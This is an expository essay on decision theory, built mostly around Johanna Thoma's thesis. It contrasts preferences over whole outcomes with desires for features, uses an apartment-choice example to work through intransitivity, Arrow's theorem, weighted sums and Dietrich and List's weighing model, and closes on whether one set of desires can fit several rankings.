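# Preferences as weightings of desires, and whether one set of desires fits several preference orders

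## Desires, preferences and what makes a choice rational

In decision theory, a preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. A desire has a single object, so someone can want a short commute without comparing it with anything. People have many desires at once, and most choices satisfy some of them at the expense of others. Philosophers and economists therefore disagree about how a person's preferences relate to her desires, and about whether her choices ought to satisfy her preferences or her desires.

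A person is choosing between two apartments. Apartment A is small, with a fair view and a short commute. Apartment C is large, with a poor view and a longer commute. She wants space, a view and a quick trip to work. Each of these desires concerns a feature that an apartment may have, and each can be stronger or weaker. But she has to choose a whole apartment, so if she would rather live in A than in C, she has a preference between whole outcomes. Johanna Thoma's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), describes such a preference as the result of weighing, in which the view and the commute together outweigh the extra space.

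### The basic terms

An outcome is a description of what an action brings about that covers everything the agent cares about. Thoma reports a test from the decision theorist James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if adding some circumstance to it would change how much the agent favours it. If the apartment hunter would like A less with a nightclub downstairs, "living in A" is not yet an outcome, while "living in A above a nightclub" comes closer to one. The standard definitions are simplest under certainty, where each action leads to one known outcome, so choosing an action amounts to choosing an outcome.

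A preference relation represents an agent's comparisons between the outcomes in a set. It is defined in terms of weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. She strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them when both hold.

Preferences are complete when, for any two outcomes x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Unless she is indifferent, her preferences are incomplete. Many choices do not require complete preferences, since a person who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four.

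Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Suppose a third apartment, B, has the best view and the longest commute, and is between A and C in size. Our apartment hunter might prefer B to A because it is larger and has the better view, C to B because it is larger and closer to work, and A to C because it has the better view and the shorter commute. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Decision theorists usually count transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and completeness somewhat less often.

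If an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, they form a ranking, and a utility function can represent it. Such a function assigns each outcome a number so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If someone ranks A above C and C above B, the function can assign them 3, 2 and 1 respectively, or 100, 7 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters. Some writers take utility to represent more than order. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory dates from 1965, spoke of "desirabilities" and read them as degrees of desire. If every outcome had a single quantity of desiredness, a transitive ranking would follow. Thoma objects that this assumes, without showing, that an agent's various desires add up to one quantity.

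Maximization is the rule that an agent should never choose an action if another available action leads to an outcome she strictly prefers. With the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B, she takes A, or C if somebody else has already rented A. With the circular preferences, no choice among the three satisfies the rule, because whichever apartment she chooses, she prefers another.

### Preferences as the standard

Most decision theorists regard these rules as an account of instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Such an account gives no grounds for criticizing the ends themselves. In one of the entry's examples, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with his aim, and anyone who denies that he has a reason to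 press it must appeal to values that do not depend on his desires.

The definitions of decision theory, however, use preferences between outcomes rather than ends. The usual way to close this gap is to treat the agent's preferences over outcomes as playing the role of ends, so that she acts rationally when she serves those preferences well. Thoma calls this view preference-based instrumental rationality. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), a chapter on the same theme, Thoma remarks that writers often assume this view without stating it and seldom argue for it.

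David Gauthier wrote in 1987, in a passage Thoma quotes, that the theory of rational choice treats particular preferences "as ultimate data". On this view, an observer may infer a person's ends from her preferences, and if the preferences meet the formal conditions, the theory accepts whatever ends they imply. Thoma reports that Robert Nozick likewise took preferences as basic in 1993 and held that desires and ends come from them through some process of filtering.

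This order has several advantages. People choose between whole outcomes, so an attitude to whole outcomes bears on a choice more directly than a liking for views does. A theorist who takes preferences as given also need not measure anything deeper. Vilfredo Pareto made a version of this point early in the twentieth century when he argued that economists had no accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure and should confine themselves to comparisons. The preference-based view also makes maximization easy to justify. An agent who chooses the outcome at the top of her ranking frustrates none of her preferences, and if preferences are the only standard, nobody can ask more of her.

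### Preferences as dispositions or as evaluations

For preferences to serve as a standard, they must be attitudes that a choice can satisfy or frustrate. Many economists use the word differently. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, defending what they called "mindless economics" in 2008, described utility maximization and choice as synonymous in the standard approach. On their account, a utility function records how a person ranks outcomes and how she behaves given her options, and the relevant data are her choices. Preferring A to C then means being disposed to choose A when both are on offer. They argue that standard economics does not study mental processes, so its concepts should not be read as descriptions of them.

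Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, rejects this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions, and that economists who speak of preferences mean total preferences, which compare alternatives in light of everything relevant. One argument for treating preferences as mental is that choices also depend on beliefs. A school-leaver chooses a degree based on what she thinks each degree will lead to and how she evaluates those results, so her choice alone does not reveal her evaluation. People also have preferences where they have no choice to make, such as which lottery prize to win.

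Thoma also describes problems internal to the disposition reading. A person can be indifferent between two outcomes and still be disposed to pick a particular one if forced to choose. And if preferring A to C meant choosing A over C whatever other options were available, circular preferences would be impossible by definition, because someone with such preferences who chooses from all three apartments must pick one she ranks below another. Thoma therefore restricts the definition to choices between exactly two options. She is less concerned by the common objection that dispositions cannot explain actions, because she thinks desires can explain them.

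If a preference is a disposition to choose, the apartment hunter's preference for A over C does not determine whether she would be right to choose A, so the standard for rational choice has to lie elsewhere. Hausman's total evaluations could be such a standard, but they could also be judgements that the agent gets right or wrong by her own desires. The claim that they are mental and all-inclusive is compatible with both possibilities.

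### Desires as the standard

Thoma argues that preferences are fallible judgements. On her desire-based view, an agent acts rationally when her choices serve her desires for features of outcomes, and her preferences over whole outcomes are at best a correct summary of those desires.

She begins from what people ordinarily say they want. Someone who longs to sail the Inside Passage longs for that, and has no view about a complete course of life that includes the voyage along with the flavour of ice cream she eats that evening. Attitudes to features also seem to explain attitudes to wholes. Philip Pettit called something close to this a platitude in 1991: people desire a prospect for the properties they think it has. (Pettit also defined desiring a property as a disposition to prefer prospects that have it when nothing else separates them. Thoma declines to follow him there, since the definition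 would make preference basic again.)

Deliberation also suggests that desires are more basic than preferences. Choosing a home in a new city can be hard even for someone who knows every relevant fact, and she decides by considering what she wants, not by looking up a ready-made preference. If preferences were more basic, it would be difficult to describe the difference between an easy choice, where every desire favours the same apartment, and a hard one, where her desires conflict, since both end in the same preference for apartment A over apartment C. John Pollock added that a mind could not store a separate comparison for every pair of detailed outcomes. Ten features that an apartment either has or lacks give 1,024 possible apartments and 523,776 pairs, but a mind would need to store only ten likings, one for each feature.

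These considerations about how people reason don't settle what their choices ought to serve, and some psychologists doubt that people even reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a view on which attitudes to features are often rationalizations. For example, habit shapes much of what people like to eat, and a person who explains her taste by citing features of the dish may be making up a reason for a preference she already had.

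The possibility of error is a harder problem for the preference-based view. Thoma imagines a diner who cares most about healthy food and so prefers the salad to the pasta in her university cafeteria. One day the salad is *Wurstsalat*, which is largely sausage, and she still prefers it. She seems to have failed by her own standards, though what she wants from her food has not changed. A defender of the preference-based view could answer that she never considered the full outcome, and that her preferences over fully described lunches were sound all along. That answer does not cover someone who considered every fact when she chose and later concludes that she gave one of her desires too little weight. If her preference at the time was itself the standard, she could not have been mistaken about how much weight to give that desire.

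Thoma's most pointed argument uses the earlier example of circular preferences over apartments. Suppose the rental agency offers all three apartments and adds an optional $25 fee for A that buys nothing. The apartment hunter would still prefer A with the fee to C, and B to A with the fee. Paying the fee seems foolish in a way that renting C does not. Thoma claims that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes can distinguish these choices, because C and A with the fee are each preferred to one other option and dispreferred to two.

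The count is right, but the claim is too strong. One possible rule excludes an option whenever some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it beats. A-with-the-fee beats only C, and plain A beats them both, so the rule excludes paying. C survives, because it beats B and neither of the options that beat C also beats B. But the rule doesn't explain why paying is foolish. It would also exclude a fourth apartment, with attractions of its own, that had the same place in the pattern. Paying the fee is foolish because she wants money and gets nothing she wants in exchange for it, and any explanation of that has to mention a feature of the outcome. So the argument still favours desires as the standard, though it supports a narrower claim than Thoma's.

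If preferences can misrepresent desires, the usual theory's principle of maximization must be weakened. At most, an agent should follow her preferences when they represent her desires correctly. Thoma welcomes this condition, partly because it offers a simple account of why a person might rationally resist a passing temptation.

In *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), Armin Schulz asks the related question of whether conative states, the states of mind that move people to act, are fundamentally single attitudes like desires or comparative ones like preferences. He argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle this, which should make one cautious about relying on Pollock's point. He sides with preferences instead, because they make it easier to explain certain patterns that researchers have observed in people's decisions.

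Thoma's position needs less revision than one might expect if Schulz is right. Schulz distinguishes single attitudes from comparative ones, whereas Thoma distinguishes attitudes to features from attitudes to whole outcomes. She explicitly counts comparisons between features, such as preferring a larger apartment to a smaller one, among the desires that choices should serve. So even if all of a person's attitudes were comparative, the basic ones could still be about features such as size, views and commutes.

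### When several rankings become possible

On the preference-based view, it makes no sense to ask whether another ranking would have suited the apartment hunter equally well, because her ranking is the standard, and a different ranking would be a different standard. This is true even though Gauthier and Nozick derive ends from preferences. Two different rankings might yield the same list of ends after filtering, but on their view the ends have no authority of their own, so an agent whose ranking puts A first should still take A. The question makes no more sense if a preference is a bare disposition to choose, since that is simply a fact about what she would do.

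The question of whether several preference orders can be correct arises once there is a standard for preferences to meet. That standard could be what is really better, and one can then ask whether betterness settles every comparison. On the desire-based view, the standard is the agent's own desires, and one can ask whether one of two rankings expresses the same desires better or both do so equally well. Thoma uses "uniqueness" for the condition that exactly one preference relation correctly summarizes an agent's desires. The fact that people can misjudge their desires does not refute uniqueness, since people also make mistakes about questions that have a single right answer. Whether uniqueness holds depends on how much a person's desires already determine about trade-offs between goods, such as accepting a longer ride to work for an extra room.

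## How competing desires can be weighed into one ranking

The table below gives each of the three apartments a score on every feature the apartment hunter cares about, to help show what her desires determine about such trade-offs. The apartment that satisfies a desire best gets 2, and the one that satisfies it least gets 0. Thoma presents the same case with ranks, where 1 is best.

| | Size | View | Commute |
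|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Apartment B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Apartment C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For now, the scores show only the order of the options. B's score of 2 for view means that B has the best view of the three, not that its view is twice as good as A's.

### A majority vote among desires

She could count each desire as one vote whenever she compares two apartments. B then beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so her preferences are circular, as before. Each desire ranks the apartments transitively, so the cycle comes from the way she combines them. Thoma identifies this as an instance of Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters with transitive rankings produce circular majority preferences.

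Giving the more important desires extra votes doesn't help much. Suppose the commute counts for 45 votes, the view for 35 and size for 20. Any two desires still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. If the commute had more than half the votes, the cycle would disappear, but the commute alone would decide every comparison. The problem is that votes don't reflect how large a difference is, so a slightly better view earns as many votes as a much better one.

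Kenneth May, a mathematician who worked on majority decisions, thought that people might combine their own criteria in this way. Moscati (2004) describes May's test of the idea in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners. The students compared the candidates in pairs at different times, never saw all three together, and could not say they were indifferent. *Stable marriage with general preferences* (Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann, 2014) describes the candidates. Candidate x was the cleverest and comfortably off, but plain. y was the best looking and second in intelligence, but had no money. z was the richest and second in looks, but the least intelligent. So x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth, which is the same pattern as the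 three apartments.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) reported that 17 students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May explained that they chose whichever candidate in each pair was better on two of the three criteria. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function comes close to representing what people prefer.

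The number of cycles is weak evidence by itself. A student who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in two cases out of eight, so if the whole class guessed, there would be 15 or 16 cycles. But guessers' cycles would run in each direction about equally often, and all 17 students' cycles ran in the direction that a majority vote predicts. If both directions were equally likely, that would happen about once in 131,000 tries.

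According to Moscati, some critics blamed the cycles on the missing option of indifference. But indifferent students who picked at random would have produced cycles in both directions, so this explanation works only if they broke their ties by counting criteria. In that case the majority rule would have governed their choices but not their preferences. The sociologist Arnold Rose raised a different doubt in 1957. He had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. They produced 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the first set did not recur. Rose attributed most of the patterns to carelessness and the rest to near ties, but carelessness cannot easily explain why the cycles of May's students all ran in the same direction.

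The other 45 students in May's experiment gave transitive answers, so if they wanted all three qualities in a partner, they were not simply counting criteria. More recent work suggests that they were typical. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He (2021) had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners and compared four transitive models with four that allow cycles. The transitive models fitted better overall, and few participants showed cycles. May had picked three candidates whose advantages were evenly opposed, so his 27 percent is a poor guide to how often people's preferences cycle in general. But his result makes it plausible that some people count criteria when no candidate stands out.

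### Arrow's theorem within one person

A majority vote is only one of the methods that work from orderings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such method has some comparable defect. He had voters in mind, but Thoma notes that a person faces a similar difficulty with her desires. Applied to her, the theorem concerns methods for turning two or more orderings of at least three outcomes into one complete and transitive ranking. It considers four conditions:

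- The method yields a ranking whatever orderings the desires supply.
- If every desire puts x above y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how each desire orders x and y.
- There is no desire whose strict preferences the overall ranking follows in every case.

No method satisfies all four. The majority vote breaks the first, since it yields no ranking for the apartments.

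A points system always yields a ranking but breaks the third condition. Suppose an apartment gets one point for each rival it beats on each desire. These points are the scores in the table, and A, B and C tie at 3 each. The agency then adds apartment D, which is one floor below A, slightly smaller and slightly further from work, with a slightly duller view. She has no reason to take D while A is available. But when she recounts the points, A gets 6, B gets 5, C gets 4 and D gets 3. Adding D has turned the tie into a strict ranking, although the order of A, B and C on each desire is unchanged.

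She could instead order her desires by priority and use a lower one only when the higher ones leave a tie. With the commute first, the ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B. This method satisfies the first three conditions but breaks the fourth, because the highest-priority desire always prevails. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proves a related result for groups whose members each judge options on several dimensions. Under conditions like Arrow's, one dimension becomes dominant, even if the members' preferences within each dimension have a structure that would normally prevent cycles.

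Dropping the first condition does not necessarily avoid the impossibility, even if the apartment hunter, who has only one set of desires, doesn't need a method that works for every possible set. Fishburn (1987), in *Interprofile Conditions and Impossibility*, also surveys impossibility theorems for a single fixed set of orderings. These theorems typically require a method to decide two comparisons the same way whenever the same criteria favour each side.

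Even with only three apartments, using just the orderings can produce a ranking that matches a single desire. To get a strict ranking with the fewest changes, she must reverse one of the three majority verdicts. Reversing "B over A" gives A ≻ C ≻ B, which is the order of the commute. Reversing "C over B" gives the order of the view, and reversing "A over C" gives the order of size. From the orderings alone, she can't distinguish a ranking that balances her desires from one that follows only one of them.

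Arrow's assumption that only orderings are available is more natural for a group than for one person. A person can often tell that she minds a long commute more than a dull view, but it is hard to establish that one voter cares more about an issue than another does. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* shows that whether an attractive method of aggregation exists depends on how far one can measure welfare on each dimension, and on whether one can compare the measurements across dimensions as well as across people.

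### Adding up weighted scores

If the scores measure how far an apartment satisfies each desire, she can multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

U(x) = w₁ × size(x) + w₂ × view(x) + w₃ × commute(x)

Suppose size has weight 0.2, view 0.3 and commute 0.5.

- U(A) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3
- U(B) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8
- U(C) = 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

The ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B, and it cannot be circular because it follows the order of three numbers. Other weights can give other rankings. A strong point can now make up for a weak one, which psychologists call a compensatory strategy. *Value-directed information search in partner choice* cites evidence that such strategies, including the weighted sum, describe people's choices of partner better than strategies that stop at the first decisive feature.

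Unlike a majority vote, this method requires the differences between scores to be meaningful, not just their order. If C is nearly as far from work as B, its commute should score 0.1 instead of 1. Each desire still orders the apartments as before, but U(C) falls to 0.45 and C drops below B. And if she can say which views are better but not by how much, then 0, 1 and 10 describe the views as well as 0, 1 and 2 do. With a 10 for its view, B scores 3.2 and comes first. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss this problem for concepts such as democracy and the goodness of states of affairs, whose underlying dimensions may allow different kinds of measurement. The choice of apartment is a small example, since a clock measures the commute but nothing comparable measures the view.

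Even when differences between scores are meaningful, a weight means nothing until someone fixes the unit of the scale it applies to. Suppose she halves the commute scores, so that A gets 1, C gets 0.5 and B still gets 0. Neither the apartments nor her desires have changed, but if she keeps the weight at 0.5, A and B now tie at 0.8 and C comes last with 0.65. To recover the original ranking, she has to double the weight to 1. In general, if she multiplies the scores for one desire by a positive number a, she must divide its weight by a. Adding a constant to all the scores for one desire doesn't change the ranking, because every apartment gains the same amount.

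So a weight of 0.5 for her commute describes her desires only together with a scale. The rate at which she would trade commute for view stays the same when the scale changes. On the original scales, one step of commute is worth 0.5/0.3, or five thirds, of a step of view. She could check this by asking herself how much of the view she would give up to get home sooner. The question of how important the commute is to her has no definite answer if it doesn't mention amounts.

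This causes trouble when people set their scales by the options in front of them, as in the table. Suppose the commutes take 10, 30 and 50 minutes, so one step is 20 minutes. If the agency replaces B with an apartment 90 minutes from work, and she still scores the worst commute 0 and the best 2, one step is now 40 minutes. To keep her trade-offs the same, she must double the commute's weight relative to the other two. If she keeps the old weight for the sake of consistency, she treats each minute as half as important as before.

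A weighted sum also places a restriction on the preferences themselves. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 what a ranking must be like to have an additive form, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa used the same kind of condition in their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. The main requirement is mutual preferential independence. Take any group of features, and compare outcomes that are alike in all the remaining features. The order of those outcomes must not depend on what the shared features are. If she prefers a small apartment with a good view to a large one with a poor view when both are 20 minutes from work, she must also prefer it when both are an hour away. Given at least three features that matter to her, each varying continuously, and a continuous ranking, this condition guarantees that

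U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where uᵢ gives the value of feature i at its level in x. With only two features the proof needs a further condition. The formula contains no weights. They appear only when someone splits uᵢ into a score and a multiplier, and she can do that in as many ways as there are units for the score.

The theorem derives values from an existing ranking, but the apartment hunter needs values in order to form one. If she infers her rates of exchange from which whole apartments she prefers, the resulting weights summarize her preferences and cannot justify them. This is not a problem for a defender of preference-based rationality. On the desire-based view, however, the rates must have some basis in the desires themselves, such as their strength, and the additive formula does not supply one.

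### Weighing sets of properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List avoid the need for scores by comparing sets of properties directly. Their model, which Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, set out, has three parts. A property is a characteristic that an alternative either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. The agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties she focuses on when she forms her preferences. Her weighing relation, written ≥, compares combinations of properties. Her preferences in state M follow from the rule

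x ≽_M y if and only if {P in M: x has P} ≥ {P in M: y has P}.

The agent compares two alternatives only by the properties she is focusing on. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe the properties that motivate an agent as her reasons, so the model links the formal theory of choice to the ordinary idea of weighing reasons.

The main example is a choice of cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation ranks {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set. This one relation produces different preferences depending on which properties motivate her. When both do, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When only sweetness does, she prefers the sweet one, and she is indifferent between two sweet cakes even if only one of them is healthy.

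Dietrich and List prove that one weighing relation generates an agent's preferences across all her motivational states exactly when those preferences satisfy two axioms. The first requires her to be indifferent between alternatives that have the same motivating properties. The second requires her preference between two alternatives to stay the same when new properties start to motivate her, if neither alternative has any of those properties. They assume that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing just the properties they share is also possible.

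The proof shows why that proviso is needed. A weighing relation must rank two combinations of properties the same way wherever they occur. Suppose the combinations S and T both occur in state M and in state M′. All the properties in S and T then belong to the smaller state made up of the properties common to M and M′. If one alternative has combination S and another has T, moving from M to this smaller state removes only properties that neither alternative has, so by the second axiom the preference between them doesn't change. The same is true of moving from M′. By the first axiom, any two alternatives with the properties in S are equally good in the smaller state, and likewise for T. The ranking of S and T must therefore be the same in M and M′.

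The apartments fit the model once each scale becomes a pair of yes-or-no properties. "At least medium-sized" and "large" replace the size scores, and the view and commute scores are replaced in the same way. Each apartment then has three of the six properties. If the size properties count 0.2 each, the view properties 0.3 each and the commute properties 0.5 each, the totals are again 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so a weighted sum is a special case of a weighing relation. The model can also represent the circular preferences, using a circular weighing relation. Dietrich and List usually assume complete and transitive preferences, which they point out amounts to assuming a complete and transitive weighing relation over the relevant combinations of properties. The model therefore describes a successful weighing without explaining how someone with conflicting desires arrives at one.

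The main advantage of Dietrich and List's model is that it distinguishes two ways a preference can change. Health may stop motivating the cake eater, or it may still motivate her but matter less to her than sweetness. Either change makes her switch from the healthy cake without sugar to the sweet, unhealthy one. Her choice between two sweet cakes, only one of them healthy, would show which change occurred. If health no longer motivates her, she is indifferent, but if she has only reversed the order of {healthy} and {sweet}, she still prefers the healthy one. Dietrich and List attribute changes in preference to changes in the agent's motivational state and treat the weighing relation as stable. In one of their examples, a person who has had gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring how rich it tastes. The formal model does not show that real changes usually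 take this form, and they acknowledge that which properties motivate someone is a psychological question.

Dietrich and List also prove that an agent's preferences in all her motivational states determine a single weighing relation, apart from comparisons that never affect a preference. Thoma asks instead whether an agent's desires determine one set of preferences. A defender of that uniqueness claim would have to show that the desires allow only one weighing relation.

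### Desires that interact

Sometimes the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose that on a quiet street the apartment hunter would rather have a balcony than a second bathroom, but on a noisy street she would rather have the bathroom. If the quiet street, the balcony and the bathroom had fixed weights q, b and t, the first preference would require q + b > q + t, so b > t. The second would require t > b. No fixed weights satisfy both.

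A weighing relation can represent this case by ranking {quiet, balcony} above {quiet, bathroom} and {bathroom} above {balcony}. Dietrich and List deliberately allow such patterns. They also consider a stronger version of their second axiom, which requires her preference between two alternatives to stay the same when another property becomes motivating, if both alternatives have that property or both lack it. If every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, the first axiom and this stronger axiom both hold exactly when a separable weighing relation generates her preferences. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same further properties to two combinations never changes their order. Any system of fixed weights is separable, but with five or more properties there are separable relations that no weights reproduce.

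A woman is choosing between two apartments on the same quiet street, one with a balcony and the other with a second bathroom. At first she ignores the street and prefers the apartment with the second bathroom. Then she notices how quiet the street is and prefers the one with the balcony. The stronger axiom forbids this change because the property that has begun to motivate her, the quiet, belongs to both apartments. The weaker axiom allows it. They don't insist on the stronger one because she seems to have done nothing unreasonable.

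The example also shows that interaction can be difficult to test for. If she chooses the bathroom on the noisy street and the balcony on the quiet one, the two features may interact in her weighing relation. But the quiet street may instead have made her think about sitting outside, which she had not considered before. Dietrich and List say that separability has testable consequences only if the agent's motivational state stays the same across the comparisons.

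A defender of fixed weights can reply that the example describes her desires badly. She wants to sit outside in peace, and a balcony provides that only on a quiet street. Fixed weights work again if "a quiet place to sit outside" counts as a separate feature. If the bathroom has a weight of 2, the balcony 1, and the quiet place to sit a further 2, the balcony loses by 2 to 1 on the noisy street and wins by 3 to 2 on the quiet one.

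This reply is convincing when there is independent reason to think she has the combined desire, as there is here. It becomes less convincing if she can add a new feature whenever the old weights fail. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,023 combinations of one or more, and if each combination can have its own weight, the weights can reproduce any ranking. They would then be no simpler than a list of apartments in order of preference, and she could not use them to work out what that order should be.

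## The case that several rankings can express the same desires

A weighted sum gives the apartment hunter a single ranking only if she has a single set of weights, and on the desire-based view those weights must come from her desires. Uniqueness is the claim that a person's desires at a given time permit only one ranking. Thoma states it for any two outcomes, saying that the agent's desires for their features completely determine whether she should prefer one of them or be indifferent. If uniqueness is false, at least two preference orders can express the same desires equally well, and the agent adopts only one of them.

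Thoma grants that at least one transitive ranking expresses the agent's desires correctly, and argues that, if so, there are probably several in hard cases, where the desires are vague or pull in many directions. Denying that only one ranking is correct doesn't commit anyone to the view that every ranking is acceptable or that every choice is open.

Thoma also draws a related conclusion from money pumps. Someone with circular preferences over the apartments will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay the $25 fee to trade C for A. She finds each trade acceptable but ends up with A and less money. Many philosophers take this as a reason to have transitive preferences. Thoma replies that if only one ranking expressed this person's desires, her circular preferences would already misrepresent them, and we could criticize those preferences without a money pump. Anyone who relies on the money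 pump argument must therefore accept that the circular preferences and at least one ranking both express her desires. This conclusion applies only to people who use that argument, and it doesn't establish that two different rankings can express the same desires, since one of the two sets of preferences is circular.

### The apartments with open weights

Let s, v and c be the weights of size, view and commute. They are positive and add up to 1. With the scores from 0 to 2 used earlier, the totals are:

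- U(A) = v + 2c
- U(B) = s + 2v
- U(C) = 2s + c

The difference between A and B is 2c − v − s. Since v + s equals 1 − c, this is 3c − 1, so A ranks above B exactly when the commute weighs more than 1/3. In the same way, B ranks above C exactly when the view weighs more than 1/3, and C ranks above A exactly when size does.

Three weights that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/3, and they cannot all fall below it. Those are the only two patterns that would produce a cycle. Every other pattern gives a strict ranking, and all six are possible:

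| Ranking | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose her desires settle only that the commute weighs more than either other feature, meaning that one step on the commute scale counts for more than one step on the others. The three weights add up to 1, so the commute's weight must exceed 1/3, which puts A above B in every permitted ranking. At most one of the other two weights can also exceed 1/3. If neither does, the ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B. If the view's weight does, it is A ≻ B ≻ C, and if size's weight does, it is C ≻ A ≻ B. Three strict rankings remain, along with ties when a weight is exactly 1/3. Her desires rule out B as her first choice but leave open whether it is A or C.

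A unique ranking doesn't always require exact weights. If her desires also give size and view equal weight, both weights fall below 1/3 and the only possible ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B, whether the commute's weight is 0.4 or 0.9. But with thousands of apartments, small differences in the weights would reverse some pairs, so a unique ranking of all outcomes requires nearly exact weights.

The calculation shows only what follows if her desires leave the weights open. Thoma gives four arguments that they do.

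### Vague desires and the self-torturer

The first argument uses a case from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990). A person permanently wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. In the version in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (Elson 2016), the device has a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, but the high settings are agony. She prefers each setting to the one before, because it brings $10,000 more and no noticeable increase in pain. She also prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million. So her preferences are circular, although all she wants is more money and less pain.

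Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare the self-torturer's case to writing a book. Writing a book takes many hours, but skipping any particular minute of work would not prevent the book from being written. They call such a project vague because no definite moment completes it. The self-torturer has the vague project of living a life relatively free of pain, which enough turns of the dial will ruin even though no single turn does. They conclude that her circular preferences are reasonable and that rationality requires only that she stop somewhere acceptable.

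Thoma borrows the vagueness for an argument about rankings:

1. The self-torturer's desire to be relatively free of pain is vague, so no single turn of the dial clearly frustrates it.
2. A transitive ranking that keeps her out of agony must turn downwards somewhere. Suppose it places setting 300 at the top and 301 below it.
3. If this were the only correct ranking, she would fail by her own desires if she stopped at 301.
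4. A vague desire doesn't draw a line between two settings that feel the same to her.
5. So if the ranking with 300 at the top expresses her desires, a ranking with 301 at the top expresses them equally well.

A step like the one from 300 to 301 cannot be valid at every setting, because repeating it 700 times would permit a ranking with setting 1,000 at the top. Thoma avoids this by starting from a setting where the agent is sure that stopping is still permissible. Being sure about 300 doesn't make her sure about 301, so she can't simply repeat the step. But a defender of uniqueness can deny that she is ever sure that stopping at a given setting is permissible. If exactly one setting is best, she may be sure that 300 is bearable without being sure that it is the best place to stop.

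Elson develops this objection by treating the puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains does not. On most theories of vagueness, it is false that removing one grain always leaves a heap, even though each instance looks convincing. Likewise, Elson argues, some turn of the dial is the first that isn't worth $10,000. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If every bit of pain counts for something and the amounts add up, then pain that outweighs $10 million over 1,000 turns must outweigh $10,000 on at least one of them.

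Elson gives a numerical example. Each setting adds 5 units of value from money, while the total disvalue of the pain grows by about a third with each turn. The net value is about 31.9 at setting 9, 32.5 at setting 10 and 31.7 at setting 11, so she should stop at 10. By setting 16 she would rather have stayed at 0. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows how two graded desires of definite strength can produce one best stopping point, though in real life she might not know where it is.

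Whether this rescues uniqueness depends on what vagueness is. On epistemic theories, there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one ranking is correct and the self-torturer does not know which. On indeterminist theories, no fact fixes where the boundary lies. Elson says that each setting in a middle zone is then a borderline case of the best setting, none is determinately better than another, and she should simply pick one. A defender of uniqueness can still say that exactly one ranking is correct and that it is indeterminate which, but then no ranking that peaks in the zone determinately misrepresents her desires. This conclusion is weaker than Thoma's claim that several rankings are equally good, but it leaves no basis for telling someone who stopped at 301 that she should have stopped at 300.

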